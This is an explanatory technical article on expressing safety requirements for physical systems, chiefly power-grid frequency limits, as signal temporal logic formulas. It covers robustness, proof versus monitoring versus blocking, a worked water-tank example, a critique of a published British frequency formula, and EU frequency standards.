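# Writing Safety Requirements for Power Grids, Trading Systems and Weapons as Machine-Checkable Specifications

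## What a machine-checkable safety specification is

A machine-checkable specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, written so that a computer can decide whether a given behaviour meets it. Computer scientists developed the idea to check programs and circuits, and engineers have since applied it to machines that act on the physical world. Power grids, trading systems and weapons already have detailed rules, mostly written in ordinary language, such as limits on a grid's frequency, limits on the risk a trader may take, and directives on when a soldier may fire. Once such a rule is written as a specification, a computer can try to prove that an autonomous system obeys it, or can monitor the system and raise an alarm if it breaks the rule.

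A proof, however, establishes only the property that someone wrote down. If an engineer proves that the controller of a water tank never lets the level rise above five metres, the tank may still run dry, and the proof remains correct. Monitors, which are programs that check a running system against a specification, have the same limit. If the specification covers only overflow, the monitor will not report an empty tank.

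### States, traces and two kinds of property

A state is a snapshot of the quantities that matter, such as the water level and the position of the inlet valve. A trace is a record of the state over time. A predicate is a basic yes-or-no test on the state, such as "the level is at most five metres". A specification combines predicates into a condition that any trace either meets or fails.

The standard account of such conditions comes from the theory of concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

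They then separate two classes of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, any execution that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The level never exceeds five metres" is a safety property because once the level reads 5.1, no later reading can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite opening stretch can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The pump eventually starts" is a liveness property because, however long the pump has stood idle, it may still start later.

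Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "The valve stays shut until an operator gives permission, and permission does come" has a safety part (the valve does not open before permission) and a liveness part (permission comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A monitor can detect a violation of a safety property in finite time, but it can never detect a violation of a pure liveness property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) explains that the two kinds of property also need different proofs. A safety proof uses a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof typically uses a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the pump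 starts within ten minutes" is a safety property because ten idle minutes are enough to show that the system violated it.

### From order to deadlines to measured quantities

Temporal logics are formal languages for conditions on traces. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into system design, adds the time operators "next", "until", "always" (written G, for globally) and "eventually" (written F, for future) to true-or-false statements. The formula G(request → F response) requires that every request eventually gets a response. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses LTL to instruct a mobile robot to keep revisiting the kitchen, to recharge periodically and never to leave wifi range.

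LTL does not measure elapsed time, so a response after one second and a response after one year satisfy the formula equally well. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator, so an author can require the response within five seconds. Its basic statements are still only true or false, though, and physical systems have voltages, levels and speeds. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces those statements with numerical inequalities on measured signals.

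A requirement from circuit design shows what the additions make it possible to express. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković consider a signal x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. STL can express the whole requirement in one line, with an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always".

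The grammar that generates such formulas is short. Writing φ for a formula, x for the measured signals and μ for any function that turns the signals into a number, an STL formula takes one of four forms:

```
φ ::=  μ(x) ≥ 0  |  not φ  |  φ1 and φ2  |  φ1 U[a,b] φ2
```

Here U[a,b] is "until" with a time window from a to b units from now. The other operators are shorthand. F[a,b] φ means "true U[a,b] φ", and G[a,b] φ means "not F[a,b] not φ", because φ holds throughout the window if it never fails within it.

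Each form has one rule for deciding whether it is true at time t and another for computing its robustness, a number that measures by how much the trace satisfies or violates the formula.

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | the value of μ at t is zero or more | the value of μ at t |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ1 and φ2 | both are true at t | the smaller of the two |
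| φ1 or φ2 | at least one is true at t | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b | the minimum for φ over that window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b | the maximum for φ over that window |
| φ1 U[a,b] φ2 | φ2 is true at some moment in the window, and φ1 holds until then | for each moment in the window, the smaller of φ2 there and the minimum of φ1 until then; then the maximum of these |

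"And" and "always" take the minimum because the worst case determines the result, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani (2025), in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements*, apply these rules, over sampled time steps, to the frequency limits of a power grid.

Small differences between versions of STL can matter. Maler and Ničković's circuit paper uses a strict "until", in which φ1 need not hold at the starting moment itself, whereas other authors require it to. STL also cannot refer back to the value a signal had when some condition became true. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this rules out some properties, such as those describing oscillations. Richer logics can express these properties, but an engineer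 who picks STL for its tools cannot include them in the specification.

### Robustness, and a tank worked by hand

A number can be more useful than a true-or-false verdict because physical measurements are noisy and models are approximate. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, observe that a true-or-false verdict on "x is at most c" treats a tiny overshoot and an enormous one alike. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, describe robustness as how much disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes.

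Take a tank whose level h, in metres, a sensor reads once a minute, five times in all. The level must never exceed 5 metres, and it must be back at 4 metres or lower at some moment between minute 3 and minute 4. In STL:

```
G[0 min, 4 min] (h ≤ 5)  and  F[3 min, 4 min] (h ≤ 4)
```

For a predicate of the form "value at most limit", the robustness is the limit minus the value.

| Minute | Level h | 5 − h | 4 − h |
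|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The "always" part takes the minimum of the 5 − h column, which is 0.4, at minute 2. The "eventually" part uses only minutes 3 and 4 and takes the larger of −0.3 and 0.3, which is 0.3. "And" takes the smaller of the two results, so the trace satisfies the specification with a robustness of 0.3 metres. If the limit were 4.5 metres instead of 5, the margin at minute 2 would be −0.1 metres and the trace would violate the specification.

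A positive number means the requirement is satisfied, and a negative number means it is violated. Conventions differ at exactly zero. Donzé and Maler count the basic predicate as true, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive. A nonzero number also guarantees that small enough changes to the readings won't change the verdict. In the tank example, any set of readings that differs from this one by less than 0.3 metres at every sample gets the same verdict.

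That guarantee covers only the sampled readings. Between minute 2 and minute 3, the level could have risen to 5.2 metres and fallen again. Fainekos and Pappas show that a verdict on samples carries over to the continuous signal if the signal cannot move further between samples than the robustness allows (with extra conditions on the sampling where the formula contains deadlines). For the limit of 5 metres, the margin is 0.4 metres, and no moment is more than half a minute from a reading. The readings therefore show that the tank stayed within the limit throughout if we also know that the pipes cannot change the level faster than 0.8 metres a minute.

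Robustness in this sense also doesn't measure lateness. If the whole trace shifts one minute later, the readings at minutes 3 and 4 become 4.6 and 4.3, so the tank misses its deadline even though the water reaches the same heights. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. If a specification combines a limit in metres with a limit in degrees, its author also has to choose a common scale, because taking the minimum means comparing the two.

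### Proof, monitoring and blocking

An engineer can put the same formula to three uses, and they differ a good deal in what they deliver.

For a proof, the engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and then shows that every trace the model can produce satisfies the formula. A proof is the strongest result available, but it is hard to get for STL. Tumova and colleagues note that verification against LTL is generally decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with an answer, whereas verification against STL generally is not. Tools therefore check STL formulas only within limits. STLmc, the tool used in *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* from POSTECH, a South Korean university, checks whether robustness stays above a chosen threshold for all behaviours of a model, up to a fixed time and a fixed number of discrete steps. Its developers tried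 it on a network of water tanks, among other models, with a bound of 20 steps where the dynamics were linear and only 5 where they needed general differential equations. A positive result means that no trace of the model breaks the formula within those bounds. The result applies to a real tank only if the tank behaves like some trace of the model, so it doesn't apply if the tank leaks and the model has no leaks.

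Monitoring needs no model. The monitor evaluates the formula on the actual trace, so the result also reflects leaks that nobody foresaw. The verdict applies only to that trace. Maler and Ničković call the approach incomplete but effective at catching faults. Monitoring assumes accurate sensors, synchronized clocks, and samples taken close enough together.

Reaching a verdict also takes time. *mstlo* (2026), a paper on monitoring live data streams, distinguishes delayed monitors, which wait until the formula's whole time window has passed, from eager ones, which report as soon as the outcome is certain. A delayed monitor for the tank would give its verdict at minute 4. If the level were 5.2 metres at minute 1, an eager monitor would report it immediately, but the tank would already have overflowed.

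A blocking filter sits between the controller and the valve and can refuse an action before it takes effect. Suppose that at minute 2, with the level at 4.6 metres, the controller requests to keep the inlet open for another minute. If the level can rise by 0.8 metres a minute, it could reach 5.4 metres, so the filter refuses. The tank does not overflow as long as every action passes through the filter and the filter's predictions err on the safe side. But those predictions come from a small model, so blocking relies on an assumption about how the tank behaves, which monitoring does not need. Where a rule concerns the action itself, such as a maximum valve opening, the filter can check the request directly.

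The monitor's speed also matters. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) presents a monitor for one of the richer logics. It lists this kind of enforcement as future work and ties it to a monitor whose delay is short compared with the controller's cycle.

Refusing a request must itself be safe, which is easy to arrange for a tank and hard for a moving vehicle. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose controller cannot simply be switched off on the road, and concludes that such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Refusal also cannot make anything good happen, so a specification that contains only prohibitions can be met by a filter that blocks everything. If the filter rejects every request to open the inlet, the level stays below five metres forever, but the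 town goes without water.

### World model, specification and verifier

In AI safety, the main source for organising these pieces is the same paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which proposes a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI" with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the tank example, the world model would be the equations for the flow of water, the specification would be the STL formula, and the verifier would be a tool such as STLmc.

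Their formal version is more general than a yes-or-no proof. The system's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed and done so far. The world model, m, takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the right probabilities. The specification assigns each pair of π and m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a temporal formula holds. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Robustness is instead a score for a single trace, in the units of the measurement.

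The phrase "relative to the world model" matters because a property proved about the model may not hold in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved over those steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent, so a valid proof can support much less confidence than the word "proved" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want monitors that check at run time whether the model's assumptions still hold.

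Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part division to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961, and they credit Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model with an earlier version for AI. Donzé and Maler describe much the same split in Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's work on ordinary programs: a description of the system, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a method for checking one against the other. The main difference with AI is the size of the job. The world model may have to cover people and institutions as well as pipes, and Dalrymple and colleagues think the specification should encode the risks a society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

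They also use the word "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider, as they acknowledge in a footnote. One of their examples is a medical system whose specification includes correct diagnosis and effective treatment, so it requires good outcomes as well as ruling out bad ones. They rank specifications from 0 (none at all) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context). Whether anyone could write an adequate specification for a general-purpose AI is in dispute, but a numerical limit on a tank or a grid belongs at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally.

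## Writing a grid-frequency bound as a formula

A grid-frequency bound is one of the easier safety requirements to write in STL because frequency is a single number with published limits and frequent measurements. It is still easy to get wrong. For example, a formula published in 2025 for the British limits accepts a trace in which frequency falls too fast and then stays below the permitted minimum for twenty seconds.

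### Why frequency falls when a power station fails

An alternating-current grid runs at a nominal frequency, 50 Hz in Britain and 60 Hz in the United States. Large generators contain heavy rotors that turn in step with it. Steam, gas or water drives each rotor while the electrical load holds it back, and the speed stays constant as long as the two match. When a power station disconnects, consumers keep drawing the same power. The remaining rotors supply the difference from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

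The swing equation describes this. For a whole grid that moves together, it reads:

```
(2H / f0) · df/dt  =  Pm − Pe − D · (f − f0) / f0
```

Here f is the frequency and f0 its nominal value. Pm is the mechanical power that drives the rotors, and Pe is the electrical power that consumers draw. Both are "per unit", meaning they are fractions of a chosen reference power. The damping D represents load that shrinks by itself when frequency drops. The inertia constant H is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotors could supply the reference power. Monir and colleagues use a more detailed form, with one equation for each generator and a term for the power flowing along each line.

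*Coordinated Control of Wind Turbine Generator and Energy Storage System* (Xu, Julius and Chow, 2018) models a 60 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds that loses 150 MW, or 0.15 per unit. At the first instant, f still equals f0 and no generator has reacted, so the frequency falls at 60 × 0.15 / (2 × 4) = 1.125 Hz per second. With half the inertia, it would fall twice as fast. H tends to decrease as wind and solar plants, which connect through power electronics, replace conventional generators.

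Engineers divide what happens next into three phases. In the inertial phase, the rotors release energy without any command, which slows the fall in frequency. *Definition and Formulation of Inertia Service Incorporating Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) explains that a slower fall gives other resources time to act before the frequency reaches the levels at which relays disconnect customers.

Primary control acts next through each generator's governor, a device that measures the drop in speed and raises the generator's power in proportion. Valves and turbines take time to respond, so the frequency keeps falling until the added power makes up for the loss, reaching a lowest point called the nadir. Because the extra power is proportional to the drop, it would vanish if the frequency returned to its nominal value, so primary control leaves the frequency steady but too low. Secondary control then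 changes the generators' set-points and brings the frequency back to nominal over several minutes.

According to Monir and colleagues, primary response in Britain has to arrive within 10 seconds and last for 20. Secondary response has to arrive within 30 seconds and can last for 30 minutes. *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems* (2025) assesses a grid by three measurements, one from each stage: the steepest slope of the frequency after the fault, its lowest point (the nadir), and the level at which it settles before secondary control acts. A formula for the whole response has to bound all three and set a deadline for the frequency to return to normal.

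### From a fixed band to a recovery deadline

Let time zero be the moment of the loss, and let f be the frequency in hertz. The simplest specification is a fixed band. With Britain's statutory limits and an arbitrary end after one hour, it reads:

```
G[0, 60 min] (49.5 ≤ f ≤ 50.5)
```

This is a safety property, but it is poorly suited to a large loss. A five-second dip to 49.3 Hz violates it, even if the grid recovers exactly as planned. A frequency stuck at 49.6 Hz for the whole hour satisfies it, although secondary control has failed. Monir and colleagues raise the first of these problems, calling earlier methods that use one constant bound conservative.

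The band also allows any speed of change, and some protection relays trip when the frequency changes too quickly, whatever its level. A second clause can limit the rate:

```
G[0, 0.5 s] ( |df/dt| ≤ 1 Hz/s )
```

STL predicates apply to signals, so the author has to supply df/dt as a separate signal. With sampled data, that usually means dividing the difference between neighbouring readings by the time between them. The absolute value makes the clause cover falls as well as rises. *Frequency Security Assessment in Power Systems With High Penetration of Renewables* (2026) writes its rate limit this way and converts it into a minimum amount of inertia at each key point of the grid. By the same step, the swing equation above shows that the model grid would need an H of at least 60 × 0.15 / 2 = 4.5 seconds, slightly more than it has, to keep the frequency from changing faster than 1 Hz per second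 after the 150 MW loss.

A third clause sets the lowest acceptable nadir, for example G[0, 60 s] (f ≥ 49.2).

The recovery deadline takes more care. Suppose the requirement in words is "the frequency returns to 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds". A literal translation is:

```
F[0, 60 s] (f ≥ 49.5)
```

At time zero the frequency is still 50 Hz, so this formula is already true before the frequency has begun to fall. Starting the window at 30 seconds removes that flaw but leaves another. Imagine that the frequency climbs to 49.55 Hz at 40 seconds, sinks back to 49.3 Hz and stays there for the rest of the hour. The formula F[30 s, 60 s] (f ≥ 49.5) holds with a robustness of 0.05 Hz, because one good moment is enough. What the operator presumably wants is for the frequency to return and stay:

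```
G[60 s, 60 min] (f ≥ 49.5)
```

The same trace violates this version by 0.2 Hz. The deadline is now the start of an "always" window, and the formula no longer uses "eventually".

*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* gives a general pattern for such requirements. For any condition φ, the formula (not φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ requires φ to become true again within time α of a violation and then stay true for time β. If φ is "f ≥ 49.5", α is 60 seconds and β is ten minutes, the ten minutes start when the frequency recovers, so an earlier recovery ends the obligation earlier.

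### A published formula and its largest tolerable disturbance

Monir and colleagues combine a rate limit, a nadir and two recovery stages in one formula, and then compute how large a disturbance a grid can take before the formula fails. Monir and colleagues presented the work at the European Control Conference in June 2025. The preprint that Monir and colleagues posted that April gives the following clauses, here with their British parameters filled in and y as the frequency:

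```
ψ1 = G[0, 0.5 s]                     ( y(next sample) − y(now) ≤ r )
ψ2 = G[0, 10 s]                      ( 49.2 ≤ y ≤ 50.2 )
ψ3 = F[30 s, 60 s]   G[30 s, 60 s]   ( 49.5 ≤ y ≤ 50.2 )
ψ4 = F[60 s, 30 min] G[60 s, 30 min] ( 49.8 ≤ y ≤ 50.2 )
```

The specification Ψ joins these clauses with "and". It also includes a clause ψ0 that the preprint never defines. The preprint doesn't define r either, though its list of parameters gives a maximum rate of change of 1 Hz per second.

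A disturbance is a pattern w, which takes values between −1 and 1 over time, multiplied by a size μ in per unit. The search aims to find the largest μ for which, under every possible pattern, the robustness of Ψ stays at or above a chosen threshold and the angle between neighbouring points of the network stays below a limit. The angle limit is there to keep the generators from falling out of step.

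No computer can try every pattern, so Monir and colleagues draw a finite number of patterns at random and look for the largest μ that works for all of them. They translate the minimum and maximum rules of robustness into constraints with yes-or-no variables and pass the problem to an optimisation solver.

Monir and colleagues first tested one generator connected to a grid so large that its frequency never moves. The answer was 0.7746 per unit. They compare this with less than 0.6 from an earlier method in *Robustness against Disturbances in Power Systems under Frequency Constraints* (Lee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2018). On a standard test network with nine buses (connection points), the answer was 1.6438 per unit and took about four and a half minutes to compute. They then simulated two kinds of generation loss on each system, one steady at first and one random, both followed by a staged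 recovery. The frequency met the limits each time.

Monir and colleagues use a theorem that limits the probability that a new pattern, drawn at random in the same way as the sampled ones, would break the requirements. The limit depends on how many patterns they drew and how many of those determined the answer. At their chosen confidence level of 95 percent, if only one pattern had determined the answer, the probability would be at most about 7 percent with 100 patterns and about 0.7 percent with 1,000. The paper reports neither the number of patterns nor the resulting limit, so the strength of the guarantee behind 0.7746 and 1.6438 is unknown.

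The guarantee also concerns random disturbance patterns, while the stated problem covers every pattern. The single generator can be checked by hand. Under a constant disturbance u, it can settle at an angle δ only if 0.8 sin δ = 0.2 + u. For u = +0.7746, sin δ would have to be about 1.22, which is impossible, so the angle grows without end and breaks the angle condition. The problem statement covers constant disturbances, and the largest one in that direction that still allows a resting angle is 0.6. If the random draws at successive moments are independent, they will almost never produce a long, steady disturbance. Lee and colleagues certify their figure against every disturbance up to the stated size, so the larger number from Monir and colleagues is not evidence that the older method was too cautious.

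The frequency formula probably didn't influence the single-generator result either. With the published parameters, a sudden loss of 0.7746 per unit changes the frequency by about 0.12 Hz per second at first and by less than 0.07 Hz in total, well inside every limit in Ψ. To four digits, 0.7746 also equals 0.8 cos δ at the generator's resting angle, and in the linearised model a steady disturbance of that size turns the rotor by exactly one radian. This suggests that the angle limit, whose value the paper does not give, determined the result.

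### One trace that passes and should not

The formula itself can be tested without a solver. Take a trace that starts at 50.0 Hz, drops to 49.3 Hz by 0.5 seconds and stays there until 10 seconds. It then sinks to 49.0 Hz at 20 seconds, climbs to 49.6 Hz by 60 seconds, and sits at 49.9 Hz from 120 seconds onwards. Evaluated from the moment of the event, every printed clause passes:

| Clause | When it applies, counted from the event | What it requires | What the trace does |
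|---|---|---|---|
| ψ1 | first 0.5 s | no rise faster than r | falls, so it passes |
| ψ2 | 0 to 10 s | 49.2 to 50.2 Hz | lowest value 49.3 |
| ψ3 | some 30-second stretch that starts between 60 and 90 s | 49.5 to 50.2 Hz | 49.6 from 60 s |
| ψ4 | some 29-minute stretch that starts between 2 and 31 min | 49.8 to 50.2 Hz | 49.9 from 120 s |

The trace satisfies each of the three frequency-level clauses by 0.1 Hz. But in the first half second it falls at 1.4 Hz per second, which exceeds the limit of 1 Hz per second. Assuming linear interpolation between the listed points, the frequency also spends 20 seconds below 49.2 Hz.

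The fast fall satisfies ψ1 because the clause has no absolute value. When the frequency falls, the next reading minus the current one is negative, so it is always below the positive limit. Only a rise can violate the clause, although the formula is meant for a loss of generation. The difference between two readings also has to be compared with 1 Hz per second multiplied by the time step. If someone set r to 1 and left out the time step, the clause would permit a rise of 200 Hz per second at the nine-bus study's 0.005-second step.

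The formula allows the low nadir because nested time windows add up. In ψ3, the outer F[30 s, 60 s] picks some moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the event. The inner G[30 s, 60 s] counts from that moment, so the earliest period it can cover is 60 to 90 seconds after the event, and the latest is 90 to 120. Both windows may have been meant to count from the event. As printed, no clause applies between 10 and 60 seconds after the event, so the frequency could take any value during that time.

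A repaired version needs only "always" clauses, all counted from the event:

```
    G[0, 0.5 s]        ( |df/dt| ≤ 1 Hz/s )
and G[0, 60 s]         ( 49.2 ≤ f ≤ 50.2 )
and G[60 s, 60 min]    ( 49.5 ≤ f ≤ 50.2 )
and G[30 min, 60 min]  ( 49.8 ≤ f ≤ 50.2 )
```

The trace now fails the rate clause by 0.4 Hz per second and the nadir clause by 0.2 Hz, but still passes the two recovery clauses. The repair involves some guesses about intent. It treats 60 seconds and 30 minutes as deadlines, keeps the printed upper limit of 50.2 Hz throughout, and stops after an hour. Like the original, it leaves the rate unlimited after the first half second. A grid operator might want to change any of these choices.

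The preprint is inconsistent about when Ψ has to hold. Its optimisation evaluates the formula once, from time zero, as the test above does, but its problem statement requires the formula to hold from every instant. Under that stricter reading, the windows slide along the trace, so the ten-second window of ψ2 eventually covers every moment. The frequency may therefore never leave the range from 49.2 to 50.2 Hz, and the trace fails at 20 seconds. For ψ3, a 30-second stretch at or above 49.5 Hz has to begin at least once in every 30 seconds. These stretches join up, so the frequency has to stay at or above 49.5 Hz from 90 seconds at the latest. By the same argument, ψ4 keeps it between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz from 31 minutes on. The rate clause still does not limit how fast the frequency falls.

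The stricter reading closes the gap between 10 and 60 seconds, but it creates another difficulty. If a second power station fails two hours later and the frequency dips to 49.6 Hz, the specification is violated however well the grid responds. A monitor that runs all day therefore needs a trigger:

```
G ( event → repaired formula )
```

Here "event" is a predicate that is true at the moment of a large loss. Two losses within an hour would still be a problem, because the dip after the second would violate the requirement to stay recovered from the first. The specification needs either an assumption that this does not happen or a clause that lifts the first requirement when it does.

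### Building controllers that satisfy a formula

Besides checking an existing trace against the formula, engineers can compute a controller whose traces satisfy it. Xu, Julius and Chow (2017) did this in *Optimal Energy Storage Control for Frequency Regulation under Temporal Logic Specifications* for two generators with battery-like storage units beside them. In their simulation, a short circuit on a line disturbs both generators, and without storage control the second soon falls out of step.

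Their MTL requirement is that frequency deviations never exceed 10 radians per second (about 1.6 Hz), and that from two seconds onwards the deviations stay within ±2 radians per second and the machine angles within ±π/2. Because robustness is computed by taking minimums and maximums, one predicate at one moment determines the robustness of the whole formula in any simulated trace. The algorithm finds that moment, adjusts the storage power to improve the margin there, and simulates again. When the margin is large enough, it uses further rounds to reduce the storage power.

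A simulation covers only one trace. Xu and colleagues extend the result to nearby traces by designing the controlled system so that a suitable measure of the distance between two traces never grows. If one trace satisfies the formula with enough margin, every trace that starts close to it also satisfies it. The journal version, *Energy Storage Controller Synthesis for Power Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications*, applies the method to a fuller grid model, where a single trace for a 0.195-second fault covers every fault that lasts between 0.19 and 0.20 seconds. This proves the formula for infinitely many traces within the model, but they all come from one fault at one location, with ten milliseconds of variation in its length.

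Both papers also contain the one-sided limit in ψ1. In the text, deviations never exceed 10 radians per second, but the formula rules out only values above +10. A generator could therefore slow by 15 radians per second during the first two seconds without violating it. The gap is short here because the two-sided band applies after two seconds.

The 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues sets both upper and lower limits on frequency. After the loss of 150 MW, the frequency must stay within ±0.5 Hz of nominal throughout and within ±0.4 Hz after two seconds. Like the repaired formula above, this one applies a wide band immediately and a narrower band from a deadline onwards. The grid includes 200 wind turbines whose output varies at random, so the designers first tighten both limits by 0.217 Hz, which requires the planned trace to stay within ±0.283 Hz and later within ±0.183 Hz. This margin covers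 the random variation with a probability of at least 95 percent. All 100 simulated runs satisfied the original formula. Xu and colleagues then added a large disturbance, lasting a tenth of a second, that the design had not allowed for. A controller that followed its planned inputs kept 99 percent of runs within the limits. One that reacted to the actual state kept all of them within the limits, though the robustness in the worst run was only 0.0016.

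A controller optimised for one formula may cause harm that the formula does not cover, such as overloading a power line to restore the frequency. *Provably Correct Controller Synthesis of Switched Stochastic Systems with Metric Temporal Logic* (2021) adds limits on the power in each line of a nine-bus network. To save computation, the method starts with the frequency clauses alone, checks which line limits the result breaks, adds those to the formula and solves again.

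Most of this evidence comes from simulation. *Hardware-in-the-loop Testing of Signal Temporal Logic Frequency Control in a Microgrid* (Ferrari Maglia, Olama and Ollis, 2020) describes a physical test of an STL frequency controller at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The controller ran on a 24-volt model of a small local grid, with two wind generators and one diesel generator. The measured frequency closely matched the simulations and satisfied the STL specification. The test shows that such a controller can run on real hardware with real delays, though the 24-volt rig is far smaller than a national grid.

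### Checking every disturbance, and checking learned controllers

Reachability analysis comes closer to the "every pattern" guarantee that random sampling cannot give. It computes a set that contains every state the system can reach when the disturbance stays within given bounds. *Formal Verification of Grid Frequency Controllers* (2021) applies it to frequency control on the nine-bus network with uncertain load. The repaired formula suits this method because it contains only "always" clauses. At each moment, all the computed frequencies must lie within the band for that moment, and all the computed rates within the rate limit. A clause with "eventually" is harder to check because different disturbances may lead to recovery at different times.

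Engineers can still monitor the grid when they have no good model of it. *Formal online resiliency monitoring in microgrids* uses MTL to compare the outputs of power converters with their operating limits during faults and cyberattacks.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error, usually act at fixed intervals, while the requirement applies at every moment. *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this mismatch for overloaded power lines. No line may stay overloaded for more than 10 minutes, and the controller reads the grid every 5 minutes. Suppose it detects an overload at minute 5 and finds it gone at minute 10. The overload may have begun just after minute 0, so it may have lasted almost 10 minutes. The rule for sampled readings therefore has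 to be stricter than the original, requiring that an overload seen at one reading be gone by the next. Cheng and colleagues prove that any system that meets the sampled rule also meets the original.

They then estimated that their learned controller meets the sampled safety property with a probability of 0.8912. The probability of meeting the original property is at least as high, so the failure rate could still be almost 11 percent. Readings every 5 minutes would be useless for a nadir that arrives within seconds. If the frequency is read every 0.1 seconds and never changes faster than 1 Hz per second, the reserve must be 0.05 Hz, by the same reasoning as for the water tank's sensor. A monitor that requires at least 49.25 Hz at every reading therefore ensures at least 49.2 Hz throughout.

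Other work on learned frequency control handles the limits without a temporal formula. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) restricts training to a class of controllers that provably settle the grid at the right frequency, and includes the nadir in the training objective. This encourages a shallow dip but does not limit its depth, since a faster recovery can offset a deeper nadir. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) places a safety layer behind a learned controller. An algebraic check screens each action in under ten milliseconds, then a simulation based on the swing equation tests whether the grid would remain stable. On a 140-bus model of the north-eastern North American grid, the frequency never fell below 59.4 Hz. If the simulation yields a predicted frequency trace, the repaired formula, with limits for a 60 Hz grid, could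 serve as its acceptance test.

*Physically Consistent SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) for Microgrid Identification* (2026) gives a reason for such a test. One of its comparison controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, held the frequency of a small grid well for half a second while the configuration matched its training. It then failed to control the frequency after a large disturbance of a kind absent from its training.

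## What grid standards demand beyond a fixed frequency band

The repaired formula checks one recorded frequency trace against fixed numbers. European grid standards contain such numbers, but they also give operators a yearly allowance of minutes outside the normal range. Britain's operator must also keep the grid ready for faults that have not happened. Some British limits are words such as "tolerable", which a computer cannot apply until someone supplies a number.

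### A yearly allowance of minutes

A synchronous area is a grid whose generators all turn in step. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets frequency targets for four such areas. Annex III gives these default values, in millihertz (mHz, thousandths of a hertz) either side of 50 Hz:

| Parameter | Great Britain | Ireland and Northern Ireland | Nordic | Continental Europe |
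|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard range (± mHz) | 200 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Largest momentary deviation (mHz) | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Largest deviation once the frequency has settled (mHz) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Recovery range (± mHz) | 500 | 500 | none | none |
| Recovery time (minutes) | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| Restoration range (± mHz) | 200 | 200 | 100 | none |
| Restoration time (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
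| Delay before an alert state begins (minutes) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Minutes a year allowed outside the standard range | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The EU's legal database lists the consolidated text of 15 March 2021 as the version in force. *Annex 3* (2025), a set of amendments drafted by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, leaves every value in the table unchanged. The amendments were still awaiting adoption in June 2026, according to Electra's *From fragmentation to coordination*. When Britain left the EU's rules, it kept the frequency parameters in its column of the table as domestic law.

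Most rows fit the formulas already described. For Britain, the recovery rows require 49.5 to 50.5 Hz from one minute after a loss, and the restoration rows require 49.8 to 50.2 Hz from 15 minutes. The 15-minute deadline is half the 30 minutes in the repaired formula.

The last row instead allows frequency to be outside the standard range for up to 15,000 minutes a year, which is 250 hours, or about 2.9 percent of the time. The allowance is the same everywhere but the ranges differ, so continental operators must keep frequency four times closer to 50 Hz than Britain's operator for the same share of the time.

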